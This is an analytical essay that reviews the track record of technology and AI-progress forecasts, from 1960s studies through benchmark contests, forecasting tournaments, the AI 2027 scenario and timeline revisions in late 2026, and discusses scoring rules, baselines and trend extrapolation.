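In three of these studies, forecasters did better on computing than on other technologies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communications came true, and no other field did better than 50%. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were better for computers and robots, but could not explain why. Albright suggested that the trends towards cheaper and more capable computers were already visible in 1967. If so, these forecasters succeeded partly by extrapolating.

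### How the rules affect the scores

Kott and Perconti's average is more than five times the 14% for long-range forecasts in the earlier study, but different scoring rules could explain much of the gap. Suppose somebody predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2001. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full credit, but it would fail under the 30% rule, which required the weapon to appear between about 2013 and 2027. Some of the forecasts they scored were also easy. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and the V-22 Osprey had first flown with them in 1989.

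Albright's rule was much stricter than Kott and Perconti's. The judges rated each prediction from 1 (remarkable) to 5 (absurd), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for "not yet". A prediction passed only if its average rating was 2 or lower. If seven judges gave a 2 and the eighth gave a 3, the average was 2.125 and the prediction failed. Kott and Perconti generally went with the prevailing opinion, so the same prediction would have passed under their rule.

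Judges have even more discretion when a forecast is vague. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true at different dates for thousands, millions and billions of users. Mullins had to interpret a 1964 forecast that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. Only 22% of the verified forecasts in Mullins's study needed no interpretation.

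Most of these forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. Kahn and Wiener came closest to doing so when they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, or they may have thought that most of the innovations had a good chance, perhaps 65–90%, of arriving.

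| Probability for each of the 100 innovations | Brier score if 45 arrive | Skill against "always 45%" |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 0.473 | −0.91 |
| 75% | 0.338 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.01 |

The forecasters were overconfident on both readings, but far more so on the first. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because they also published a list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of up to 83%.

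A success rate means little without a baseline, and a 1981 study of mental health care, which Kott and Perconti cite, has an unusually clear one. Its forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about 5% of the time, so the result is modest evidence of skill.

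Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that predicted dates fall anywhere in the next 36 years and events anywhere in a 59-year span. Muehlhauser found this baseline unconvincing. The statistical test also doesn't support the conclusion that every method beats guessing, because it could only show that a method was worse than a guess. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, which was not significantly worse than guessing, but that does not show that it was better.

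The comparison between methods is weak too, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. Of the 38 successes for quantitative trends, 19 came from one NASA report. Without it, the success rate for trends drops from 49% to 38%, the same as for models. The new data also reverse the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only 19 of the 58 events predicted by experts had happened, compared with 52 of the 78 predicted from quantitative trends.

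Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But a forecast has a measurable timing error only if the event has happened, which excludes 187 of the 423 forecasts. Many of the excluded forecasts predicted things that had not arrived, so forecasters were probably too optimistic about technology more often than the timing errors suggest.

All five studies score only predictions that somebody made, so a technology that nobody predicted can't lower the score. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. It matters more for jumps than anything else about the scoring, because a forecaster could miss every jump and still score well on the predictions they did make. Forecasting contests avoid this problem, at least for the abilities they ask about, by asking everyone the same questions in advance.

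### The benchmark contest and the persuasion tournament

Steinhardt's 2021 contest asked for full probability distributions on four benchmarks. When it began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters' median predictions were 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 figure was. The best score reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

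A trend line would not have helped forecasters in 2021, because the published MATH scores gave no sign of the jump. One reader of *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt's review of the first results, recalled that the only scores published at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models had not used two techniques that later raised scores: writing out the working and choosing the most common of many answers. The forecasters could still have stated wider ranges. One of them complained that the contest's software limited how wide a range could be, but thought the result would very likely have been above the 95th percentile even without that limit.

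By the second year, forecasters had two scores from which to extrapolate. A straight line through 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022 gives 85% for June 2023, or 89% if the line is drawn in log odds. The best score was below 80%, so both extrapolations were too high, whereas most people's forecasts were too low. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* compares several groups and finds that AI experts did fairly well. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters kept underestimating progress after machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

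The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave 169 experts and superforecasters a much wider range of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
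| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. So a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain the errors about AI.

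Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicts no change or one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Someone who picked a rule by its average score could have chosen the one least able to forecast a jump.

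### Expert forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results.

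The test behind this apparent five-year error had only 15 problems, as a commenter pointed out. The previous leaders had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would score that high. Luck could therefore account for part of the gap, and forecasters predicting a record on a short test should allow for it.

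In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. Within a year, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, that its AI agents had found.

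Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites an even more cautious survey from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. If the probability is spread evenly over time, that median implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. One early success doesn't prove that an estimate of 4% or 6% was unreasonable. Todd, who follows AI closely, had given a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off".

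Todd's article compares how well several groups forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

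Todd also graded five forecasts made for the panel. Three results fell inside the stated ranges, and the other two were far above them. In August 2025 Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The pattern across groups is convincing, but the errors are not all independent, so counting them overstates the evidence. Scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and long software tasks all rose partly because reasoning models improved. Anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong on every such question. Ten such errors are little better as evidence about a forecaster than two or three independent ones.

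### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They included many numerical predictions so that people could check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the predicted quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in.

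In the scenario, the takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after about 32 months, at the end of 2027. At 75%, it would start after about 28 months, in August 2027.

A single percentage combines predictions that differed widely in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The percentage also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted every prediction equally.

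The forecasters found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory they had meant to publish, and 0.66 times the pace of the one on their chart, which contained an error. Readers who trusted the chart would have expected too much progress, but METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, the obvious alternative in April 2025, was too slow.

Some well-known predictions did much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous site, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counts only one of five settled forecasts as a success, the one about a mathematical olympiad gold medal. The four failures include claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so this is hardly a fair sample. It also grades predictions by whether they came true by their deadline, whereas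 Todd gives company leaders some credit for predictions that come true a year late.

A larger record is the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, its writers count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. They grade their own predictions but publish every verdict. Like the older technology forecasters, they choose which events to predict, and people are more likely to publish a prediction that something striking will happen than one that it won't. This may partly explain why published predictions often place events too early, while answers to fixed questions about AI have mostly been too low.

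### Trend lines from the same dates

Forecasters forecast poorly if a simple trend line would have beaten them. If they had no trend line to use, or it missed just as badly, their error may reflect a lack of evidence.

| Question | People's forecast | Trend line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | No usable trend | 50.3% |
| AI reaches olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% | No scores existed | July 2025 |
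| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 to 3.5 hours | 3.7 to 11 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $144 billion to $197 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 | No AI had solved one | September 2026 |

Revenue is the clearest case of poor forecasting. Todd reports that superforecasters predicted $90 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller xAI. That revenue had risen from $4.7 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, and another year of the same growth would bring it to $197 billion. The 2024 figure may have been too low, but starting from $6.4 billion, as one forecaster suggested, still gives $144 billion. Someone forecasting in the middle of 2025 had less evidence, but by January public information was enough to expect more than $90 billion.

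FrontierMath is less clear, because the forecast depends on which score the trend line starts from. The best score was 2% in late 2024, 24% once o3 appeared, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending the trend in log odds from 24% gives 55% for September 2026, while extending it from 2% gives 91%. The outcome was 94%, close to the second forecast, but starting from 24% would have seemed just as reasonable at the time. A straight line in percentage points from 2% gives only 70%. Todd attributes part of the error to not having appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

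Todd also did not know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was sensible given the uncertainty, and would have looked wise if progress had slowed. By the end of 2025 there was more evidence for the fast trend, and Todd's forecasts improved.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared AI models with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in roughly 15 months. The institute forecast that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville,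 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up, a few months before the central date and well within the range.

Another set of contests suggested the opposite. On the forecasting site Metaculus, teams of AI systems compete against professional forecasters, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series.

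| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A straight line through the first four scores falls by about 3.5 a quarter, which would put the spring 2026 score below −30. Instead, the AI team almost matched the professionals. In summer 2026 the difference was too small to show that the professionals were still better, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. Both contests tested much the same ability, but in autumn 2025 one trend line pointed to parity within about a year while the other pointed to a widening gap. Four noisy scores were too few to justify a trend line, but a forecaster who had seen only the Metaculus results would have had little reason to expect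 parity so soon.

### A revision prompted by evidence from inside a laboratory

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply brought forward its forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In mid-August Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

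The main reason was METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. From it they derived an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical level, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

A good model can give a 4% chance to something that then happens, and METR's estimate was itself uncertain. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely when the acceleration is that large as when it isn't, a forecaster who started at 4% should move to about 29%. To believe the estimate outright, the forecaster would need much stronger evidence or would have to judge that 4% was too low to begin with. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

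They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027, even if AI speeds up research no further. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on information from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

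The group's earlier revisions were towards later dates. By February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had published a scenario set in 2027, had moved their median dates for fully automated coding to 2029 and the early 2030s. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than a long run of corrections towards earlier dates. But the latest revision was large enough to suggest that their August forecast was too confident, or that they had very little of the relevant evidence.

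Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Anthropic's staff could see much of this evidence before any outside forecaster. They knew how their unreleased models performed and how much of the research those models were doing. METR began its work inside the company only in August, the same month as the AI Futures Project's previous forecast, and outsiders later saw a redacted version of its findings. Such access may also explain why company leaders did relatively well in Todd's comparison. However, they also stand to gain from optimistic forecasts and can help make them come true by deciding what to train and when to release it.
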